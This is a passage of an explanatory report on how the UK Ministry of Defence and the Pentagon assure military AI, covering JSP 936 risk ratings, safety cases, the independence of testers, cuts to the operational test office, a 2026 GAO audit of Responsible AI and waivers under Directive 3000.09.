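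The ministry bases the directive on five ethical principles. Teams must assess a system's effects on people (human-centricity), establish who is responsible for its outcomes (responsibility), and make sure the relevant people understand it well enough (understanding). They must also act against unintended bias and harm, and show that the system is reliable, robust and secure. The principles therefore cover safety as well as other matters, such as whether recruitment software treats applicants fairly.

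Each use of AI gets one of five risk ratings, based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Critical and Severe risks go to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Moderate and Minor risks stay with the organisation concerned, such as the Army, which can delegate them further.

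The rating depends on residual risk, which the ministry defines here as the risk if the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". The weakest inference in the safety case, about how well the safeguards work, could therefore determine who judges the case. If the assessors of the invented classifier assume that operators catch 90% of its errors, the risk may look Moderate, and the service that wants the drone can approve it. If they doubt that figure, the rating could rise and the decision would go to people with less of a stake in the drone.

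Weapons have a partial safeguard against this. The ministry gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", meaning the use of physical force, and calls for referral to its AI policy unit. But the referral requirement could be read as covering every such project or only those with a high rating.

Many of the directive's technical duties would supply evidence for a safety case. Teams must carry out a hazard analysis, define the operating context and set performance targets for that context. They must show that the AI meets those targets, with a level of confidence that matches the risk. They must test the AI across its whole operating envelope, including the edges, and show that it behaves safely outside that envelope. They must also keep three separate sets of data.

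The names of these sets can mislead, because the ministry uses "test data" for the data developers use to decide when to stop training and "verification data" for the independent set. Teams should collect the verification data separately where possible. The four qualities the ministry wants in the data are the same as in AMLAS. The ministry takes them from a 2021 paper by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, two of whom also worked on AMLAS.

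The ministry's requirements are stricter for evidence than for argument. Teams must include the particular safety risks of AI in the wider safety case, and suppliers of safety-related models must provide evidence for a safety argument. But the ministry only recommends that teams argue that their verification and validation are sufficient. A team could therefore submit many test results and leave the reader to judge whether they are sufficient.

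The directive also allows a comparative argument. Where AI replaces an existing method, a team may be able to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. For the invented classifier, the team would have to measure how often operators wrongly pick out ambulances without its help. The team would also need to choose the right unit of comparison. If the classifier lets an operator examine five times as many vehicles per mission, the same risk per vehicle means five times as many mistakes per mission.

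The ministry accepts that vague requirements, poor traceability and unpredictable behaviour create a risk in the assurance process itself. It states that teams must not adopt AI where this risk is too great, but gives no threshold, so the rule depends on someone being willing to apply it.

### Two years of putting it into practice

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who has to make sure its AI projects have appropriate assurance. The organisation's executive board sends the second permanent under secretary an annual statement backed by evidence that auditors can check.

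The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first round of statements. Seventeen organisations, ranging from the Army and the Royal Navy to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, had appointed officers. The ministry described its implementation of responsible AI as being at a "formative stage". Over half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority reported that they were not yet using AI. The biggest challenge across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. The officers also reported that it was still hard to turn general policy into guidance for particular uses.

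The officers check that an organisation has suitable processes and ways to escalate problems. They do not test or certify systems, and the ministry states that they are not responsible for assuring individual systems. An officer could therefore honestly sign a statement that an organisation has good processes even if its drone is unsafe.

The progress report is weak evidence of safety. The ministry concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but bases this on the organisations' own statements, which it only summarises. The report names no system that failed an assessment or that an officer stopped. The ministry also promises action on "the report's recommendations", but the public version lists none.

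In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements and sorted the difficulties of applying them into eight areas. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, these include the adequacy of evidence and argument, evidence management, human-AI interaction, and ethics. Cockburn and Farrow concluded that the directive is a foundation that needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. They interpreted the text, so their work can show which requirements are hard to apply but not how often programmes fail to meet them.

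Some of the missing guidance now exists. *Supporting Resources*, a web page on military AI ethics, lists a toolkit for assessing ethical risk as part 2 of the directive. The Defence AI Centre, the ministry's technical hub for AI, has a handbook that covers a system's life cycle, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that the centre also has an assurance framework with a template for model cards, a risk assessment based on the five ratings, and guidance on questions to ask. The ministry has launched an AI Model Arena, which tests models in realistic missions and under attack.

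But CSIS found no defined process for using the Arena's results in continuing assurance after purchase. Evidence from before the contract and evidence from service may therefore never be combined in one safety case. Since April 2026 the ministry has also had a three-month fast lane for buying software and AI, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million take an average of 6.5 years to award. A supplier that hasn't kept records from the start is unlikely to build a good safety case in that time.

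Demand for outside help with safety cases may be too weak to create a supply. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that a range of factors limit both demand and supply.

### The framework proposed for the Pentagon

The Pentagon already has hazard analysis, test rules and security reviews, but separate offices handle them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the results in one argument. The team came from the Pentagon AI office and two research organisations. Their proposal does not bind any programme.

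They give an example of what separate reviews can miss. Security testers check a robot's software for the usual weaknesses, and a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both are satisfied, but neither considers that an attacker could make the robot move dangerously by putting a pattern in front of its camera. A single argument that the robot moves safely would at least give somebody a reason to ask about the camera.

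The process has three phases. A programme first describes the system and its mission, defines the claims, and decides what evidence they need and who will review it. It then runs assessments, fixes problems, and builds the argument until the reviewers accept it. After the system enters service, the programme monitors it, manages changes, and reassesses it when necessary.

For every system, the top claim is that it will do what the programme bought it for, and that its risks will stay acceptable, as long as units use it within its stated limits. This is broader than a safety claim. Kapusta and colleagues also count damage to the mission as a harm, so a missed enemy vehicle and a wrongly targeted ambulance can appear in the same argument. A commander has to weigh both, but an official reading such a case should check that a gain in effectiveness hasn't been allowed to offset a loss of safety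 without anyone deciding that it should.

Their definition of "assured" is more troubling. A system is assured when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it, but both conditions can be met when the claim is false. By that definition, the Nimrod arguably became assured in 2005, when the people responsible accepted its safety case.

The framework also requires developers to establish the criteria by which stakeholders express their confidence. It sets no acceptable level of risk, prescribes no methods and assigns no roles. This is meant to let programmes reuse existing standards and avoid repeating tests, which is reasonable for a department that buys everything from payroll software to missiles. However, developers who help set the criteria have an obvious interest in how strict they are. The British directive is firmer on this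 point because it specifies which rank approves each level of risk, though the American proposal is clearer about how to build the argument. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes would need more detail before they could use it.

### Bias, paperwork and doubt

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The Nimrod team is the standard example, and a supplier with a contract at stake has an even stronger motive to do this. One response is to require a search for counter-evidence. For each claim, the people writing the safety case can record in advance what result would defeat it, as in the last column of the table above, and someone else can try to produce that result. This works only if that person has the time, skill and freedom to succeed.

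The objection to paperwork concerns both cost and attention. A reviewer who receives 34 documents for one component may check that all 34 exist and never ask whether the argument holds. A safety case can be short and still refer to long evidence. The case for the invented classifier fits in a table with five rows. Checklists take little effort and are good at catching forgotten tasks, such as comparing the digital fingerprint before take-off. They work best as evidence for one claim within the argument.

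Reviewers may also reach different verdicts on the same case, a worry that *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports from discussions with people involved in certifying machinery. Few people know both safety engineering and data science, and suppliers may want to hide parts of the argument to protect their intellectual property. The paper still defends the approach as flexible and cost-efficient, because engineers can concentrate on what contributes to safety. Auditors can also handle disagreement more easily when they can point to the same line of an argument. If one of them rejects the step from planted errors to real ones, programme staff know which trial to run next.

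The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows how much confidence a safety case deserves. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five supporting claims, all five could be true with a probability as low as 75%, and most safety cases have far more than five claims. Even a small doubt about the whole argument can outweigh the number it supports. Let $x$ be the reviewer's doubt, $p^*$ the claimed error rate and $p_{\text{bad}}$ the rate if the argument is wrong. The rate to expect is then at most

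$$\bar{p} = (1-x)\,p^* + x\,p_{\text{bad}}$$

For the invented classifier, $p^*$ is 1 in 20,000. Suppose the reviewer has a 5% doubt and thinks that a flawed argument could conceal an error rate of 1 in 100. The expected rate is then about 1 in 1,800, which is eleven times the limit. Even a doubt of 0.5% would double it. (This doubt is a personal judgement about the whole argument. It is different from the 5% in a statistical test, which covers only the luck of the sample.)

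Nobody has a reliable way to measure $x$, so a precise figure for confidence in a safety case would mean little. But the formula shows that an official has options besides asking for more evidence, because the harm from a mistaken argument also depends on $p_{\text{bad}}$ and on how many people the system can affect before anyone notices. The official could restrict the hypothetical drone's first 50 missions to open country, require a second operator to check every proposal, and relax these limits if the records from those missions agree with the safety case.

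## Independent checking and the staff to do it

Someone other than the authors has to check a safety case, and the check is less useful the more it relies on the authors' work. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the serious faults in a system. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of the faults get past both. If the second reviewer uses the first one's data, tools and list of hazards, they will tend to miss the same faults. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 12% get past both. With perfect correlation, 20% do, because the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed.

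IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation, distinguishes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the checkers had no part in developing the system, form their own understanding of it, and use their own tools or shared tools they have tested. Managerial independence means they work for a separate organisation, choose what to examine and how, and can report their findings without the developer's permission. Financial independence means the developer does not control their budget, so it can't stop an unwelcome test by cutting its funding.

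All three are relative. An army test team may be independent of the company that built a radio and still answer to a general who wants the radio. For the main bodies that check defence systems, the three tests give roughly these results:

| Body | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own testers | Weak: they share the developers' data and tools | None | None |
| Programme office | Partial: it often relies on the supplier's evidence | Independent of the supplier, but responsible for cost and schedule | Pays for tests and the system from one budget |
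| Service test agencies | Strong | Independent of the programme, not of the service | Partial: programmes pay for much of the testing |
| Operational test office | Strong, if it has the right specialists | Independent of the services, not of the defence secretary | Independent of the services, not of the secretary |
| Pentagon AI office | Partial: it develops some AI itself | Weak for any AI that it promotes | Weak: one leadership funds both promotion and oversight |
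| UK Military Aviation Authority | Strong | Independent of programmes and commands, not of the ministry | Independent of programmes, not of the ministry |

A programme office can be tough on a supplier, because it doesn't want to pay for a radio that fails, but a bad test result also delays its own programme. The service test agencies don't have that conflict, but they answer to the leaders of their service, who usually asked for the system.

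The Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority after the Nimrod Review to regulate military air safety. It writes the rules and checks that units and suppliers follow them. It is part of the Defence Safety Authority, outside the commands that fly aircraft and the teams that buy them. But the ministry still funds it, and some of its officers can expect to return to the services they regulate. Its remit is also narrow. It would examine whether a drone could crash into a village, but would probably do much less about a component on the drone that mistook a school bus for an army lorry.

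### The cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the operational test office in 1983. A letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross opposing recent cuts attributes the decision to scandals over poor testing, including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The director reports directly to the defence secretary and to Congress. By law, a major programme can't start operational testing until the director has approved the test plan in writing. It can't move to full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the system works. The director has no veto, so officials can still buy a system after a damning report.

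On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to drop any function that was redundant or that the law did not require. His memorandum also ended the office's contractor support. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* quotes him as saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of the best systems to the troops, and that he expected the changes to save $300 million a year.

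The charge of redundancy has some truth in it, since each service already has its own test agency, but Congress wanted the office as a second check in case those agencies were wrong. Warren and Norcross also complain that the Pentagon has never produced the analysis behind the decision or the savings estimate.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes the results a year later. The number of authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 in June 2025, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. (Twenty of the original 126 were vacant, according to Breaking Defense.) GAO's breakdown by unit shows an uneven recovery:

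| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The May 2025 column adds up to only 89. The other 37 posts may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, according to Military Times. One of the directorates handled policy and emerging technologies, so the office that wrote the Pentagon's manual on testing AI appears to have lost its unit for new technology.

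The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. The cuts did not cause every removal, since some programmes had finished testing, ended or merged. In other cases, the office decided that its oversight was no longer necessary. That reason is hard to judge from outside, because an office that has lost three quarters of its posts has a strong incentive to find oversight unnecessary.

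Although the list was shorter, the office went from about two listed programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts to nearly six just after them. If the list has stayed at 173, the ratio in January 2026 was nearly four.

Action officers, the staff who follow individual programmes, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know, including electronic warfare. This weakens the office's technical independence even though its legal status hasn't changed. Officers who can't judge how a radar copes with jamming, or evaluate a set of training data, have to accept the programme's or supplier's account.

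The officers also lost access to the central store of test data for about two months, because the reorganisation interrupted the contract of the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit contractor that runs it. The office has also lost some of its secure workspace, which makes it harder to oversee classified programmes.

The office also lost seniority. Its senior deputy directors had roughly the standing of a two-star general when dealing with the services, Military Times reports. More junior action officers now do the deputies' work in addition to their own. Rank matters when testers have to tell generals that a system they favour doesn't work. The current director told GAO that he or she is trying to turn these roles into more senior supervisory posts.

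Middle-tier programmes are the least protected. The law doesn't explicitly require the office to oversee them. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, but by February 2026 only 15 of about 110 were on its oversight list.

GAO raised three matters for Congress to consider in this audit but made no formal recommendations. Congress could explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier programmes and others outside the major category, such as classified ones. It could look at whether the director has enough authority over staffing and senior posts. It could also act to give the Pentagon its own store of digital test data and the office more secure workspace.

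Congress has already tried to protect the office's budget. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, it told the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Warren and Norcross argue that GAO's findings show the department isn't complying. Lawmakers also directed the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026.

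GAO's evidence is stronger on the cuts than on their consequences. The figures for posts and programmes are simple counts, but the warnings about undetected shortfalls come largely from action officers, who have an interest in the size of their office. GAO identified a risk but no case in which a faulty weapon reached troops because of the cuts. That is only weak reassurance so soon after the cuts, because nobody knows what the tests that were not run would have found.

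### Removing the test reports from public view

The office's annual reports have been one of the public's main sources of unclassified information about whether major weapons work. On 30 July 2026 its director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of them, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues only after an FBI background check.

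The Pentagon says it restricted the reports because foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The argument has some merit, because a language model can read 25 years of reports in minutes and collect every remark about a particular radar, which would take an analyst weeks. But the old reports had been public for years, so any serious adversary could already have copied them, and POGO (2026), an advocacy group, has put archived copies online. The restriction therefore does little to hide the old weaknesses, and would protect secrecy mainly by withholding future reports.

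Restricting access to the reports may also conflict with the law. The passage that Warren and Norcross quote requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls", so there seems to be little reason to put it behind an identity check. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes online publication as a legal obligation. The department briefly removed the reports once before, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but still gave printed copies to news organisations.

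Officials with access cards can still read the reports, so the restriction doesn't directly weaken the tests. But a programme manager has less reason to fix a fault if journalists and voters won't read about the failed test. The secretary can also cut the office's staff, and without a public record, outsiders have few ways to notice whether its work is getting worse.

GAO works for Congress, so it is independent of the Pentagon in all three senses, but it has met a similar obstacle. Earlier in 2026, defence officials blocked the public release of its annual report on the F-35 fighter by labelling it controlled information.

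### The audit of October 2026

The Pentagon's AI office is also short of overseers. The department calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". The approach consists of ethical principles from 2020, six tenets that the deputy secretary set out in a 2021 memorandum, and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, examines the department's progress.

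Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the AI office's Responsible AI Division is allowed ten staff but had only three in February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 planned efforts were incomplete. That is slow progress for a plan from 2022, though the count gives equal weight to a training course and a method for testing weapons.

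The Responsible AI Working Council, where staff from across the department are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into difficulties that collaboration could have eased. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it must meet.

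GAO recommended that the AI office write a charter and deal with the division's staffing, and the department agreed to both. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that it had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the audit appeared. The department has had longer to act on older recommendations. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that it had not clearly defined who was responsible for what in its AI work, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that it could not fully identify its AI workforce. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO now wants Congress to consider ordering the department to act on both problems.

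Auditors also surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the services except the Coast Guard, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, which take sequences of actions through software tools. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

| Question | Answers from ten projects |
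|---|---|
| Do any of the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said that none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |

GAO didn't choose the ten projects at random and warned against generalising from them, so they can't show how common any of this is. Even in a random sample of ten, three "don't knows" would fit a true share anywhere between 7% and 65%. The department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher.

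The survey does show some gaps. Respondents from at least four projects could not match any of their project's requirements to the tenets, and testers can't check a system against requirements that nobody has written. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tenets are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, described them to NPR as a memorandum, not a department instruction.

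Teams that reported risks in the survey may simply have done their hazard analysis, so the four that had found none may be more worrying. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, mostly while the council wasn't meeting, and practice could have improved since.

*Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), Bot Mutiny's blog post about the audit, reports two comments that bear directly on technical independence. A Marine Corps respondent said the tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. Filling the seven vacant posts would not solve either problem.

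### Whether an office that promotes AI can assess it

The AI office (CDAO) leads the department's adoption of AI and oversees whether that adoption is responsible. Its officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, while reducing policy barriers. On its website, the office also promises to create trust in AI and to accelerate a set of "Pace-Setting Projects".

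There is a decent argument for this combination. Few people in government understand machine learning, and most of those who do want to build things. An office that helps develop AI can attract such people and knows where models usually fail, and its reputation suffers if a model fails in service. Good testing can also speed adoption, because commanders are more willing to use a system whose limits they know.

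People can be confident in a system without evidence that it deserves their confidence. If a test shows that a model is unsafe, an office whose goal is faster adoption has to report a result that slows adoption. In the 1970s the United States faced the same problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split up the commission and gave regulation to a separate body.

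The Pentagon is currently pushing to adopt AI quickly. Hegseth said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", and the department has a Barrier Removal Board to waive rules that slow AI down. Congress has ordered a cross-functional team to assess AI models, but the team needs some independence from the people promoting those models.

In August 2025 the department also moved the AI office from under the deputy secretary to under the head of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of the office's predecessor, who thought the force would take the move as a sign that AI was not a priority. Supporters saw it as a step towards a uniform push for AI. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes,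 the office's acting deputy, said the office could now work much faster. He may be right, but neither side's argument deals with independence, even though the overseers now report to an official whose main job is to develop technology.

The AI office can still do useful testing, and it could reasonably write test methods, supply tools and help programmes find faults. A negative result from the office is especially credible if it hoped for a positive one. Its favourable results need checking by testers who have no stake in adoption, and an official deciding whether to field a system shouldn't count the office's approval as an independent check.

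### Testers inside the programme and outside it

Embedded testers work with the developers from the start. If one joins a team building a pedestrian detector for a truck and notices in the third month that the team has no images of people in snow, the team can collect some that winter. A separate tester who first sees the finished detector three years later can only report that it fails in snow. Embedded testers can also keep up with software that changes every few weeks.

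MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that GAO compared Pentagon policies with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly as the design changes and keep asking users for feedback. GAO found that policies for the major and middle-tier pathways largely did not reflect these practices, and made 13 recommendations. The department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Warren and Norcross, it had addressed none of the recommendations by August 2026.

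The drawback of embedding testers in a development team is that they gradually become co-authors of the system they test. A tester who asked for snow images, for example, will tend to believe that the new images solved the problem. Testers may also work beside the developers every day and depend on the same manager for their next job. IEEE 1012 allows checkers to work inside a development team, but they give up some independence in return for faster feedback.

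Schmidt and Guertin (2025) argue for a separate office in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. They were the office's last two directors before the cuts, so they are well informed but not neutral. They argue that independent operational tests have repeatedly exposed serious flaws that others missed, and that a good demonstration or a contractor's report can make a system look ready when it isn't. Parts of a force that work alone may also fail together. For example, a drone might lose its connection to a particular network under certain conditions, and a tester embedded in the drone programme may never see that network.

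They favour more automation, simulation and AI in testing, but warn that cutting human testers before reliable tools exist could leave the Pentagon without either testers or tools. They also think that less testing could slow adoption, because commanders will hesitate to rely on a system with undocumented quirks. This is plausible for commanders who have a choice, but one who urgently needs drones may use them anyway.

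The two arrangements suit different jobs, and a programme can use both. Embedded testers can look for faults and help fix them, and a separate team with its own budget and an independent test set can then judge the finished version. The separate team may start early by reading the design documents and planning its tests, as long as it doesn't help build the model or show the developers its test data. The main drawback is that the programme needs two groups of people who understand machine learning.

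The National Academies committee that studied Air Force testing in 2023 saw this partly as a leadership problem. It proposed that the Air Force appoint a general or senior civilian executive with AI expertise to champion AI testing, and give them the authority and money to make programmes plan for testing from the start. Public documents do not make clear whether the Air Force appointed anyone. Two years later, it was still building its own structure for governing AI and had trouble getting good practices from other parts of the department, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the October audit. A champion could at least have argued for the testers' budget at a senior level, though someone inside the Air Force would not have been independent of it.

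## The authority to approve, refuse and waive

Officials who check a system can find a serious fault and still lack the authority to keep it out of service. An official who can only advise may report that a truck's brakes are dangerous, but the buyer can order the truck anyway. An official with the power to delay can hold the truck back until the programme meets a condition, such as an approved test plan. An official with the power to refuse can keep it out of service unless someone more senior overrules the decision. A waiver, by contrast, is an official decision to excuse a programme from a requirement in a given case.

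Waiving a test differs from accepting a residual risk. When testers have measured how badly a vehicle's brakes fade on long descents, the official who accepts the risk knows roughly how large it is. If the official waives the brake test instead, the brakes may fade just as badly without anyone knowing.

One office can hold different powers at different stages. The Pentagon's operational test office can delay a major programme by withholding approval of its test plan, but after the tests it can only advise, while the milestone decision authority can refuse approval. In the UK, JSP 936 requires approval from more senior officials as the risk increases.

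The rules also have to specify what happens when an official never answers. An understaffed office can block a programme without giving a reason if silence counts as refusal, but lets through every system it has no time to examine if silence counts as approval. Military Times reports that Representative Don Bacon complained of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what" at a May 2025 hearing on the Pentagon's AI work.

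### Which rules bind the Pentagon

The Pentagon's rules on AI and testing come in several forms, and the form largely determines who can set a rule aside:

| Instrument | Who issues it | Who can set it aside | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Nobody, unless a law allows it | Approval of operational test plans for major programmes |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | The president | The June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security |
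| Directive | The defence secretary or deputy secretary | Either of them, or an official the directive names | Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons |
| Manual | An office with delegated authority | That office or its superiors | The 2024 manual on testing AI |
| Guidebook | An office | Anyone, because it is advice | The 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI |
| Department memorandum | Any official with authority over the matter | Depends on who signed it and how | The 2021 tenets for responsible AI |

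In its December 2025 audit of weapons testing, GAO reviewed the Pentagon's policies instead of its guidance because programmes must follow the policies, whereas the guidance is generally optional.

Department memoranda are the hardest to rank. The 2021 tenets don't bind programmes, although GAO's Alissa Czyz told KJZZ that the department had "signaled" that programmes should implement them. The Department of War's 2026 AI strategy is also a memorandum, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed it himself, and it consists largely of orders with deadlines. One requires the Pentagon AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, so the six-page memorandum can override a much longer guidebook.

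The requirement to keep an independent test set away from the developer is in a manual, so the Pentagon could drop it without asking Congress. A statute gives stronger protection. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a section that forbids the secretary to eliminate certain teams that simulate cyberattacks in operational tests without first providing a certification to Congress. But statutes are hard to change, so a law that fixed a particular test method for neural networks might soon require one that testers had abandoned.

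### The senior review of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued it in November 2012. FAS's *Weapons Autonomy* gives the original definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

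The Pentagon rewrote the directive in January 2023. Breaking Defense reports that it grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of decisions and a working group to guide programmes through them, but set no major new limits on what programmes could develop.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to control each shot. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite an analyst at the Congressional Research Service who explains that a person may assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own.

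Cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines and unguided munitions are outside the directive altogether. Among the weapons it does cover, the 2023 version exempts four kinds from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only objects such as missiles
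- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles in a similar way
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The exemption for defensive weapons is understandable, because an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to choose a target. But it would probably cover a Patriot battery guarding a base, even though Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

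The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters more for learned components. The invented drone classifier only proposes targets, so a weapon that relied on it would be exempt from senior review even if operators accepted nearly every proposal. The directive classifies weapons by the role their designers gave the operator, but the drone's safety depends on how many wrong proposals the operator catches.

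The directive also uses a system's function, rather than its technology, to determine whether it needs senior review. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes an official who pointed out that not all autonomous weapons will use AI. A weapon that runs entirely on hand-written rules may need senior review, while a neural network that advises a human may not.

A weapon that needs senior review goes through it twice. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. It needs unanimous approval again before anyone uses it in operations, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. Any one of the three officials can therefore refuse it at either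 review. Refusal is much cheaper at the first review, but the reviewers have only plans to judge. By the second review they have test results, but the programme may already have spent several years and a great deal of money.

Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or ask an operator for further instructions. If its operating state later changes, for example because of machine learning, it must go through testing again. These demands are sensible, but they leave the test methods open. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive contains no specific protocols for testing AI.

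Any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The waiver can't remove the separate legal review. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons. The public therefore can't tell how often, if ever, the reviewers refuse weapons.

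On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on AI in national security. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* reports that it gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 rules are the latest that outsiders can examine. The Pentagon may have changed them without publishing the new version, but a 2023 law requires it to brief Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change.

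Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. Even a small change in wording could matter a great deal, because the definitions determine which weapons need approval from three senior officials.

### What Congress learns about waivers

Section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver of the directive. The Pentagon must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and say how long it expects the waiver to last. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. Kraus (2026) writes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the section gives Congress some insight into the Pentagon's legal analysis.

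This duty to report gives Congress no power to block a waiver. A unit could use a weapon for four weeks before any committee hears about it, and the committees don't have to publish the notice. The duty covers only waivers, so a weapon that fits one of the four exemptions requires no notice.

Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Pentagon must state how long a waiver should last, but need not tell Congress if it extends the waiver beyond that period. Under an earlier act, it must also report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, including any with a waiver. Basumallik and colleagues warn that older waivers may not appear in these reports. They suggest a notice for every extension and regular updates on any waiver without an end date. The June presidential memorandum is stricter about a different kind of waiver. Small Wars Journal (2026)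 reports that agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly breach the memorandum's policy, and that a waiver of this duty can last no longer than a year.

Congress could also put the directive's requirements into statute, where the Pentagon couldn't change them by itself. The draft defence acts for fiscal 2027 would partly do this. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify which people authorise, supervise and stop a use of force. The Senate version contains much more detailed rules but doesn't directly address the existing waiver. If Congress passed it in that form, the Pentagon and the committees could easily disagree about whether the waiver still applied.

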